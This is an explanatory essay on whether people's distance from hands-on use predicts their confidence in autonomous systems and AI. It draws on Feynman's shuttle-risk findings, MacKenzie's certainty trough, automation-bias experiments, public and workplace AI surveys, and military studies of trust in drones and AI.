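# Does distance from hands-on system use predict confidence in AI autonomy?

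## What does the claim about distance say, and where does it come from?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does part of its work without a person approving each step. People who write about these systems often claim that confidence in them grows with distance from hands-on use, so that the official who buys a system believes in it more than the person who has to work with it. The claim predates modern AI, and people make it about complicated technology in general. The best-known evidence for it concerns a spacecraft, and the sociologists who built theories around it studied physics laboratories, nuclear missiles and climate models.

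The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

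The pessimists had flight data to support their estimates. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early faults in new designs and estimated a failure rate of perhaps 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle flew with two such rockets. NASA officials answered that Ullian's rockets were unmanned, and that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

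Later flights support the engineers' estimates. *The numerology of risk in space flight*, a set of notes, quotes a 2005 New York Times count of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been about 31 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been under one in a million. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and Feynman talked to the engineers after the accident, when it was easy to be pessimistic. But hindsight does not change Ullian's count, and the flight record cannot be reconciled with the managers' figure. Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to look perfect to keep its government funding, or that the managers may have sincerely believed the figure because what their engineers knew did not reach them.

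The shuttle's flight computers were autonomous in much the modern sense. They flew the whole ascent and much of the descent, and could have landed the shuttle too if NASA had not left it to the pilot to lower the landing gear. Feynman thought highly of how NASA checked this software. An independent group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested each release as a customer would. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests as unnecessary. They were therefore more relaxed than Feynman even about a component he considered sound.

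### What counts as distance

The engineers in Feynman's appendix designed, tested and maintained the shuttle but did not fly it, so the appendix is an awkward basis for a claim about users. An operator is someone who works directly with a system in its real task, such as a pilot, a nurse, a missile crew member or an engineer who runs AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own). The shuttle's operators were its astronauts. A decision maker is someone who chooses whether to fund, buy or deploy a system, or give it more authority. Distance is how far a person's work is from using the system directly. Autonomy is how much the system acts without a person approving each step.

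Confidence is the belief that a system will perform its task as expected, while trust is willingness to rely on it when its failure would do harm. Someone can trust a system without having much confidence in it. For example, Feynman compared the astronauts to test pilots, who should know their risks and who fly anyway. Safety climate is staff's view, as reported in surveys, of how seriously their organization treats safety, so it reflects their opinion of the employer more than of any machine.

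Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, and people can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes something close to each in a study of accidental deaths involving computers. He suspected that aircrews relied so heavily on inertial navigation, which works out a plane's position without outside signals, that they did not always check it against other sources. On the American frigate Stark, which two Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, the operator of the electronic warning system had switched off its audible alarm after too many false alarms. MacKenzie could not establish whether the system gave a warning that day.

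Even with these terms fixed, "distance" can mean four things in everyday talk. A person can be far from using a system, far from designing it, far from harm if it fails, or far above the people who run it in the hierarchy. Someone can be distant in one sense and close in another. A drone pilot uses the aircraft all day but is safe if it crashes, while a patient on a ventilator never touches the controls but bears the consequences of every fault. Rank and experience can also vary separately, since a general may once have served on a missile crew and a junior purchasing officer may have neither rank nor experience. Feynman's managers differed from the engineers in rank, in technical knowledge and in having a budget to defend, so the thousandfold gap between their estimates can't be attributed to any one kind of distance.

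Use and design are the easiest pair to confuse, because both sound hands-on. *Simulation as a Social Process in Organizations* (Hoffman, 2007), a review of sociological research, describes Lucy Suchman's study of AI researchers who regarded everyday human interaction as trivial to their work. They designed software as if plans fully determined what people do, and workers who tried a prototype help system for a photocopier got stuck. Those researchers were close to the design but far from its use. The review also describes Sherry Turkle's finding of the reverse among Macintosh owners, who called the computer transparent when they could see how to make it work, without needing to know how it worked.

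A failure of the Patriot air defense system in the 1991 Gulf War shows how much can depend on the difference between understanding a system and knowing how people use it. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact form in binary numbers, so converting the count into seconds introduced a tiny rounding error. A software upgrade corrected the conversion in some places but missed one. The resulting discrepancy grew as a battery ran without a restart, reaching about a third of a second after 100 hours, enough for the radar to look for a fast missile in the wrong place. According to MacKenzie, the Army had found the problem and warned users about "very long run times", but officials did not treat it as extremely urgent because they wrongly presumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. On February 25, 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia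 had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to fire at an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American troops died. A restart would have taken 60 to 90 seconds, and the corrected software arrived the next day. The crew were in a position to know how long their battery had been running, but the Army had not told them how long was too long.

### Enchantment and the trough

The idea that people are more certain about research the further they are from it owes much to the sociologist Harry Collins, whose *Changing Order* (1985) examined attempts to replicate a laser, the search for gravitational radiation and some experiments on the paranormal. Experimental skill depends on know-how that nobody has written down, so when a replication fails, scientists cannot tell from the failure alone whether the original finding was false or the replication was done badly. People in the field are aware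 of that doubt, while people outside it mostly see the published result.

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins said that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". He explained that the further a person stands from the real work, the more decisively perfect, or decisively wrong, the science looks. Outsiders can therefore be more certain than insiders in either direction. Citing the phrase to show that distant managers trust machines too much leaves out the outsiders who are certain the science is wrong.

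MacKenzie's version of the claim includes the scoffer. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) starts from the expectation that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and that the ignorant fear it, which is roughly the opposite of Feynman's finding. MacKenzie called this expectation an oversimplification and proposed a curve on which uncertainty is high among the makers of a technology, low among its committed users and high again among people alienated from it. The dip in the middle is the certainty trough. MacKenzie offered the curve as a schematic, so it shows the order of the groups but not how far apart they are.

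The missile case behind the claim comes from an earlier book, MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which drew on extensive interviews with engineers who developed guidance systems, military officers and senior defense officials, including former secretaries of defense. Much of the argument was about how close to its target a warhead would land. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile at an enemy, so the book's accuracy figures came from test ranges, radio data from missiles in flight, computer models and many assumptions. Officers planning around the missile had the resulting figure without the knowledge of its weak points that the engineers had gained by helping to produce it.

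Doubters at the far end had different reasons. Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964, wanted more spending on bombers and made the supposed accuracy of missiles a campaign issue. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's post on MacKenzie's argument, complains that the horizontal axis therefore combines closeness to the production of knowledge with politics, including which branch of the military a person serves in, whether that person is running for president, and how he or she thinks the Cold War can end well. This seems right, since Goldwater need not have been any further from the missiles than a senator who admired them and was on the other political side.

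So there are three simple accounts, and they disagree about the same four people.

| Person | Confidence if familiarity breeds it | Confidence if distance from use breeds it | Confidence on the certainty trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Highest | Fairly low | Low |
| Operator | High | Lowest | High |
| General who buys the system | Fairly low | High | High |
| Outside critic | Lowest | Highest | Low |

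Critics don't fit a straight line on which confidence rises with distance from use, since nobody is further from use and critics are by definition unconvinced. The straight line and the trough also differ on operators. On the straight line, the operator doubts the system more than the general does. On the trough, both should be confident because they depend on and are committed to a product that somebody else made, while the designer has doubts. A survey that found missile crews as sure of their weapon as the generals would count against the straight line but not against the trough.

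Putting the operator in the trough takes some interpretation, because MacKenzie's middle group consists of committed users, and a nurse who hates a device is not one. The theory can also be made to fit any answer the nurse gives, since a confident nurse can be classed as committed and a doubtful one as alienated. To test the trough, a researcher has to measure commitment separately, before asking anyone about confidence.

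Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald Mackenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggests extending MacKenzie's account of accuracy to AI, but another reason for caution is that users can learn more from running AI than missile crews could from their weapons. Missile crews rehearse but have never carried out their weapon's real task, so using it taught them almost nothing about where a warhead would land. An engineer who runs AI agents sees them succeed and fail all day. Any effect of use on confidence should be stronger where users see results.

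Feynman's appendix reports estimates for the shuttle's main engine alone that provide a small test of these accounts. NASA management put the chance of an engine failure ending a mission at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the Marshall center, who reported to that management, said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engine, said 1 in 10,000.

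Feynman also made a rough estimate from the engine's history. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. It seemed fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds of running, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the known but unsolved problems. The Marshall engineers' estimate was close to this. Rocketdyne's engineers were more than thirty times as optimistic as Marshall's, although the trough predicts that makers will be uneasy. Only the familiarity account predicts confident makers, and it doesn't explain management's confidence. The Rocketdyne interviews are weak evidence, because they were informal and a manufacturer has reason to speak well of its engine, but there are overconfident makers elsewhere too.

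### Makers who believe in their models

For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent time among climate scientists who build general circulation models, the large computer models that project how the climate will respond to human emissions. Lahsen interviewed both the modelers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, and concluded that modelers are sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models.

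Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a blog post by a critic of climate modeling, reproduces two passages from the study. In one, meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who wanted a chance to check the models against the weather, complain of the modelers' "fortress mentality". In the other, a group of modelers jokes about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with the model. The joke is poor evidence of overconfidence because, as a reader remarked under the post, people who joke about a problem like this have usually noticed it. The meteorologists' complaint is better evidence, though it comes from people the modelers had kept out.

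Hoffman reads Lahsen's fieldwork as showing that modelers become deeply attached to the truth of their simulations when the underlying science is unsettled, despite thin observational data or perhaps because of it. Meteorologists, for instance, did not agree on how clouds affect the heating and cooling of the Earth's surface. Where observations are scarce, modelers rely on the simulation instead.

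Isaac Held, a climate modeler, replied in the comments on Climate Audit that most modelers spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. Held added that some oversell their work and others are modest to a fault. Neither Held nor Lahsen counted how often makers are the worse judges, but both descriptions can be true because Lahsen claimed only that this happens "sometimes".

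MacKenzie could partly reply that the excluded meteorologists look a lot like the alienated group at the far end of the curve, whose doubts the trough predicts. But the trough does not predict the modelers' confidence. Lahsen also reads the trough as making a second claim, that the makers of a technology are the best judges of its accuracy, and the fieldwork counts more strongly against this one. If outsiders can see faults that the makers cannot or will not see, then closeness to the design does not guarantee good judgment, and doubt at a distance does not show ignorance.

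Lahsen also objects to the distance axis itself. Several sites contribute to a climate model, and makers and users are hard to tell apart, because a scientist who writes one component uses others written by colleagues elsewhere. An engineer at an AI company who writes code with the company's own agents is also both maker and user. Such people have no single "distance from the technology", so the curve gives no prediction for them until somebody specifies which distance is meant. The trough still fits the missile case and perhaps others, but a person's place on the diagram is not enough to infer their confidence, let alone the quality of their judgment.

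### What a fair test needs

Most of this evidence compares people who differ in too many ways at once. To isolate the effect of use, a researcher would have to ask everyone about the same version of the same system at the same time. Confidence in the shuttle is different from confidence in its main engine, and NASA's officials did not even accept that the history of unmanned rockets applied to the shuttle.

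Comparing people's confidence also requires asking them all the same question. Feynman's engineers gave probabilities, but NASA, in the document he quotes, preferred "engineering judgment" to "numerical probability usage" for manned flight. It is therefore not obvious that the two sides disagreed about a number in the way the figures suggest. Questions about autonomous systems are also easy to confuse. "Will it work?" is about confidence, "Would you rely on it?" is about trust, and "Should we buy it?" is partly about the price and the alternatives. An operator who would not rely on a machine and a decision maker who would buy it may have identical beliefs about it.

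A test of the claim should compare people of the same rank who differ in whether they use the system, such as officers of one grade with and without time on it, or hospital managers who do and don't still work shifts on the ward. An experiment that sorts people by their background in AI is closer to measuring distance from design than distance from use. Even within one rank, people often choose what they use. Enthusiasts volunteer for a new system and skeptics avoid it, so use could look like a cause of confidence when it is a result. Randomly assigning people to use the system removes this problem, as far as an employer will allow it. The next best option is to measure the same people's confidence before and after they start using the system.

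All of that would show whether confidence changes with use, but not whose confidence is justified. Operators may be too suspicious or decision makers too trusting, and either would produce the same gap. To tell which group is right, a researcher needs to measure how reliable the system is under the conditions in which people use it. A Patriot battery that had just been restarted could track a Scud, but one of the same model with the same software could not after running for 100 hours, so a single failure rate for both would not have described either accurately.

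## Does using AI more raise or lower trust in it?

Using AI more can raise or lower trust in it, depending on how much experience a person already has and how researchers define trust. In an experiment across nine countries, people with some background in AI relied on an AI adviser more than people with none, but those with the most background relied on it less than those with some. Polls mostly find that users are more hopeful about AI than non-users, though nearly as worried. In offices, executives often use AI more than their staff do, so their enthusiasm for it is poor evidence that distance from use raises confidence.

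### The aircraft experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, a task that junior military personnel might do with a computer's help. About 1,000 people took part in each of the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's identifying features hidden.

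In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and people could switch to it or keep their own. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described to people as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. The experimenters randomized the adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct. They mainly measured how often people switched.

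The researchers could not randomize people's background in AI, so they measured it with an index. Familiarity, meaning whether someone had heard or read about AI, made up two fifths of the index. Experience, meaning programming and the use of an application the person recognized as AI, made up another two fifths. Knowledge made up only one fifth, because the two quiz questions were so hard that just 25 of 9,016 people got both entirely right. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching rose and then fell as scores on each of these measures increased.

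| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest score | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People with no background in AI are wary of it and lean slightly toward algorithm aversion. People with a little background think they understand AI but don't know where it fails, so they are the most prone to automation bias. Those with a lot of background know when to check it. Familiarity was associated with the largest rise, ten points, compared with five for experience. Having heard about AI seems to matter at least as much here as having used it, and nearly every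 minister or chief executive has heard about it.

The estimates for people with high scores are less certain than the table suggests. The estimates for the whole index come from an equation in which the log odds of switching change by 1.289x − 1.547x², where x is a person's score. This peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, where the fitted curve only rises. The highest score was 0.86, where the equation gives a switching rate of about 19 percent. It gives 16 percent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. The raw averages, without statistical controls, peak earlier, around the middle of the sample, and level off among the top quarter. So the curve probably does bend, but it is unclear where, and the most experienced people seem about as ready to switch as the least experienced, not less.

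Switching is also not the same as automation bias, since some of the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser. Whether people switched in the right direction is a better sign of judgment. Among participants who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than spoiled a right answer rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

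Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched answers on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. That difference is larger than the one between the bottom and the peak of the AI background index. Real operators usually know both the task and the machine, whereas the participants had only five rounds of practice at the task. They were also civilians, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy, found less automation bias there than among the public.

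### Why a curve defeats the simple rule

Because trust rises and then falls with experience, knowing that a buyer has less experience than an operator isn't enough to predict which of them trusts the system more. The fitted equation gives a switching rate of 20 percent for someone who scores 0 on the index, 25 percent at 0.4 and 21 percent at 0.8. A buyer at 0 would therefore rely on the system less than an operator at 0.4, but a buyer at 0.4 would rely on it more than an operator at 0.8, although the gap in experience is the same. If the buyer scored 0 and the operator 0.8, a researcher would find almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that experience has no effect.

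A bend like this could explain why people can cite real examples on both sides. Operators who have just received a new system may trust it more than their managers do. A few years later they may trust it less than their managers do, even if no manager has changed their mind. This is speculation beyond the experiment, which compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

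The curve resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, where confidence is also highest in the middle. But MacKenzie's middle group is confident because it is committed to a technology, whereas the people at the peak of this curve only know a little about AI in general. The index also counts programming as experience, so it mixes closeness to design with closeness to use. The effects are modest, since a five-point difference is real in a sample this large but would be hard to notice in a group of twenty people.

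### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it, which at first seems to contradict the lower end of the curve. They measured AI literacy, or objective knowledge of AI, mostly with multiple-choice tests, and compared it with how inclined people were to use AI. The result surprises most people. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers with higher literacy.

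Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more inclined to let a chatbot do their written assignments, on a scale from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. In a sample of 1,006 people representative of the United States, ten fewer correct answers on a 25-question test was associated with a preference for AI over a human about one point stronger on a seven-point scale. Among 401 online workers, lower scorers had also used AI tools more often in the previous six months. This counts against treating use and knowledge as the same thing, but the relationship was weak, with test scores accounting for only about 7 percent of the variation in use.

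In another sample of 1,000 people, low scorers were slightly more receptive to AI than high scorers, even though they had less confidence in it, rating it as less capable and fearing it more. Tully and colleagues attribute this greater receptivity to awe. To someone who doesn't know how a program can write a poem without feelings, the poem seems magical and therefore appealing.

If that is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the final study, it reversed for those tasks. People with lower literacy were keener than others on AI for jobs such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while people with higher literacy were keener on it for jobs such as checking the outlet's facts and sources.

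Identifying aircraft is closer to checking facts than to writing opinion pieces, which may be why the people who knew least about AI in the nine-country experiment were not the most eager to follow its advice. The results may also differ because Tully and colleagues fitted straight lines, which cannot show a peak. Their participants typically answered more than half of the questions correctly, so many may already have been past it. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other. Neither study establishes the direction of cause, because nobody in either one learned about AI and then answered the questions again.

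The result for the online workers matters most for the claim about distance. A person can use AI every week and, like Turkle's Macintosh owners, have little idea how it works. A questionnaire that adds use and knowledge into a single "experience" score will give this person a middling score, similar to that of someone who has studied AI closely but rarely uses it.

### What users and non-users tell pollsters

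Polls usually measure attitudes rather than knowledge or reliance, and their questions are often about society. Gallup and the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans whether advances in AI would make national security risks better or worse. Thirty-seven percent said better and 41 percent said worse, and non-users were more pessimistic than users (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The poll covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI*).

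This is weak evidence that using AI builds trust in it, the opposite of the usual claim, because pessimism about AI is different from low confidence in it. A person can expect AI to make the country less safe because it works well. In the same poll, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades, which people would be unlikely to expect of a technology they considered useless.

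Distrust can also keep people from using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of those who don't use chatbots, 76 percent said they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (2026). More of them, 83 percent, said they just weren't interested.

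Using AI does not seem to remove worry about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026 half of Americans, and 48 percent of daily users, described themselves as worried about AI. Daily users do think better of the people who make it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more. Among daily users, 44 percent chose an AI company's chief executive and 34 percent their member of Congress, while the public as a whole preferred their member of Congress by 34 percent to 26. In another survey, University of South Carolina researchers found that familiarity "cuts both ways": people who engaged more with AI were generally more optimistic, but professionals in knowledge and creative work, whose jobs are more exposed to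 automation, were especially alert to the risk of losing them.

Comparisons between countries suggest that people trust AI more where they use it more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80 percent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly, and between 40 and 48 percent trusted it. However, online samples in poorer countries overrepresent educated city dwellers, and countries differ in many ways besides AI use.

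Changes over time point the other way, at least in the United States. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it both rose significantly over the past year, but Gallup's latest survey with Bentley University found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. If using AI reliably improved people's attitudes toward it, those attitudes should have kept improving, unless something else in the news outweighed that effect.

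People who work on AI are the most optimistic group. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of US adults. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 percent. Pew defined experts as authors and presenters at AI conferences whose work relates to AI, so they are close to design, and the certainty trough predicts that people in that position will have doubts. They had also chosen AI as a career. Only 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of US adults expected a positive effect on elections, a question that is more about human behavior than about what AI can do.

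### Executives who use AI more than their staff

The claim that distance from use predicts confidence assumes that people who decide on a system don't use it. That is true of missiles and ventilators, but people who decide on office AI often use it themselves. Gallup's workplace polling, reposted by the blog Mr. Branding (2026), found that 44 percent of leaders, 30 percent of managers and 23 percent of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) used AI frequently. In 2023, leaders were only eight points ahead of individual contributors.

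Most surveys that compare ranks come from companies that sell AI products or advice. BCG, a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI, surveyed 11,749 people for *AI at Work* (2026). Accenture, another consultancy, surveyed 3,000 top executives and 3,000 employees in July and August 2026. Section, which sells AI training and software, surveyed 5,000 office workers for the January edition of *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). The best evidence is academic. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and put many of the same questions to about 3,000 US employees.

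| Survey | Source | Use of AI | Opinion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Academics and central banks | US executives 1.7 hours a week, US employees 1.8 | Expected productivity gain over three years: US executives 2.3%, US employees 0.9% |
| BCG | Consultancy | At least several times a week: leaders 93%, frontline staff 74% | Agents will be important in two to three years: leaders 86%, frontline staff 57% |
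| Section, January | Training vendor | Daily: top executives 57%, all workers 22.5% | Excited about AI: top executives 74%, individual contributors 32% |
| Accenture | Consultancy | Daily: leaders 41%, employees 43% | Would trust an agent with a task from start to finish: employees 53% |

In the BCG and Section surveys, leaders use AI more and think better of it, so these figures do not suggest that their enthusiasm comes from distance. In its June edition, Section found that top executives were more than twice as likely as individual contributors to have access to tools that can run agents, and five times as likely to have had training on agents. Some of the difference in opinion may reflect the tools people have.

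Still, using AI often doesn't help people answer some questions about it. In the same June survey, 57 percent of top executives said AI was widely integrated into their company's workflows, but only 18 percent of individual contributors agreed. Section's chief executive calls the top executives "delusional", though Section has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a remedy. Executives can't learn how the accounts department uses a chatbot by using one themselves. They depend on reports from below, so distance from other people's work can mislead even those who use AI daily.

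BCG asked regular AI users of each rank how AI had affected them, which allows a rough comparison of leaders and staff who use it about equally. Sixty percent of leaders said it saved them at least a workday a week, against 42 percent of frontline staff, and 77 percent of leaders said they enjoyed their work more, against 57 percent of frontline staff. So frequency of use does not account for the whole gap. The comparison is rough because "regular" covers everything from a few times a week to all day, and because leaders can choose which parts of their work to hand over. Rank made little difference to concern about accountability for what AI does, which was among the top three concerns of 46 percent of leaders, 47 percent of managers and 46 percent of frontline staff.

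Yotzov and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, since the executives and employees they surveyed reported almost the same weekly use. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because executives picked from broad bands for all kinds of AI, while employees estimated their hours with generative AI in the previous week. Still, neither group is obviously more distant from AI, and their forecasts differ sharply. US executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3 percent over three years and cut employment by 1.2 percent. Employees expected it to raise productivity by 0.9 percent and employment by 0.5 percent.

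This probably reflects a disagreement about staffing rather than greater faith in the technology among executives. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which goes up if a firm sells the same amount with fewer people. Each group's two forecasts add up to the change it expects in total sales, about 1.1 percent for executives and 1.4 percent for employees. The two groups therefore expect AI to achieve about the same amount, but disagree about whether it will do so with fewer people. Executives decide on hiring, so they may know something that employees don't. Employees were also more positive about the past three years, in which 91 percent of executives at US firms saw no effect on productivity.

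Accenture's survey includes only one direct measure of trust in AI, the share who would trust an agent from start to finish, and Accenture reports it only for employees. Fifty-three percent would, and half of the employees already worked regularly with agents, so the figure at least partly reflects experience. The summary also describes leaders as "more measured" about the year ahead and employees as optimistic, but this doesn't show a reversal of the usual pattern, because the two groups' outlooks were largely about other things. Leaders had become more cautious about business. The share expecting domestic revenue growth fell from 90 percent in January to 71 percent, and fewer expected to hire, though three quarters still planned to spend more on AI. Employees' optimism was largely about their own jobs, with 66 percent feeling secure, up from 48 percent.

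Leaders can also be confident in AI agents but doubt that employees are ready to work with them. The staffing company Adecco found that 45 percent of leaders expected agents to be part of workflows within a year, compared with 30 percent of workers, according to HR Dive. Yet 70 percent of employees said they were ready to work with agents, while only 39 percent of leaders were confident that employees were ready. Leaders can therefore appear more or less optimistic than workers, depending on which question a survey emphasizes.

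None of these surveys covers both ranks' views of the same system doing the same job, and general AI use is a weak proxy for experience with a particular system. An executive who spends 1.7 hours a week with a chatbot learns something about chatbots, but not necessarily about an agent that issues refunds without anyone's approval. If the firm buys such an agent, its operators will be the customer service staff who deal with its mistakes, and the executive may be far from hands-on use.

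## Do soldiers trust autonomous weapons less than their commanders do?

No study has shown that they do, because researchers haven't asked a weapon's users and their commanders the same questions about it. The evidence that troops distrust unmanned weapons starts with a survey of about 450 Americans who direct air strikes from the ground, reported in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018). The sample included controllers, who guide pilots to targets near friendly troops, and observers, who help find the targets. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked them whether they would rather have support from a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations.

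Most respondents preferred crewed aircraft when the danger was greatest. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), 63 percent preferred them when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), almost 90 percent preferred them when the enemy was nearby and a strike could easily hit friendly troops. In interviews, controllers said they would choose one crewed A-10 attack jet over ten flown remotely. Some imagined drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers, too far from the fighting to feel anything for the troops in it.

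A crew flies each of these drones, mainly Predators and Reapers, from far away and talks to the controller by radio, much as a fighter pilot does. So the drones are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense of weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The respondents were therefore judging a pilot who could not get hurt as well as a machine. Nobody asked them about weapons with no pilot, though they might feel the same about those.

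### Would more time with drones have changed their minds?

Askonas and Howard, a controller who had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft in Iraq, objected that few of the respondents were likely to have used an armed drone. Before about 2010, there were too few armed drones for most troops outside special operations to have used one, and the Marines still had none of their own. Controllers in special operations units, who had worked with drones the most, had come to trust them. If this is right, troops distrusted drones because they had not used them, which is the opposite of the claim that using drones leads to distrust.

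Macdonald and Schneider replied with comparisons from their data. Respondents who had directed an armed drone in combat did not have significantly different aircraft preferences from the rest. On average, drones made up only 20 percent of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Those above this average leaned slightly more toward drones, but if experience made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 31 percent of the time (p = .308). Knowing the crew seemed to matter more. The share who preferred drones or had no preference was twice as high among respondents who had more contact than average with drone pilots, though this difference was not statistically significant either (p = .1146).

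Neither result proves that experience has no effect. Macdonald and Schneider recruited respondents through referrals, so groups of friends with similar views may be overrepresented, and p-values assume a random sample, which this was not. For security reasons, they also did not ask who belonged to special operations units, so they could not check the group that their critics considered most important. But in both comparisons, respondents with more experience leaned toward more acceptance, and nothing in the survey suggests that working with drones made people trust them less.

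Anderson and colleagues, most of whom flew drones or had worked with them, also objected that the observers in the sample were not certified to direct strikes, and that about half of the Marines' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favor those aircraft. They added that in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to risk injuring friendly troops, and some landed within 25 meters of them. The ground commander must explicitly approve such a strike, so in these cases both the controller and the commander were willing to rely on the drone.

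That is trust by Macdonald and Schneider's definition, willingness to use an unmanned aircraft. It does not show that controllers would have chosen the drone over a crewed aircraft with the same weapons. The Reaper's Hellfire missile has a smaller warhead than the bombs that fighters usually carry, so it may be the only safe choice in a crowded city, whatever the controller thinks of remote pilots. Much of this fighting also came after the survey, and opinions may have changed by then.

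A drone's crew has the most hands-on experience with it, but the survey left out pilots of both kinds of aircraft because they might be biased toward their own. The drone pilots who criticized the survey trusted the aircraft more than the troops under it did, but they had an interest in defending it, and a stray missile would not hit them. These pilots were closer than the troops to the drone's use but farther from the harm it could do, so a controller's doubts about drones can't count as an operator's doubts without explaining which kind of closeness matters.

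### Officers who may become generals

Senior officers are more cautious about autonomy than the claim implies. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, such as how precise the system was, what it was for, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. After each description, officers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

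Averaged over all the other features, trust was .59 when the system was fully autonomous and .68 when people and the machine shared control. Officers also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so their trust didn't simply rise with the amount of human control. Full autonomy in a system that carried out strikes cut trust further, with an estimated effect of −.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

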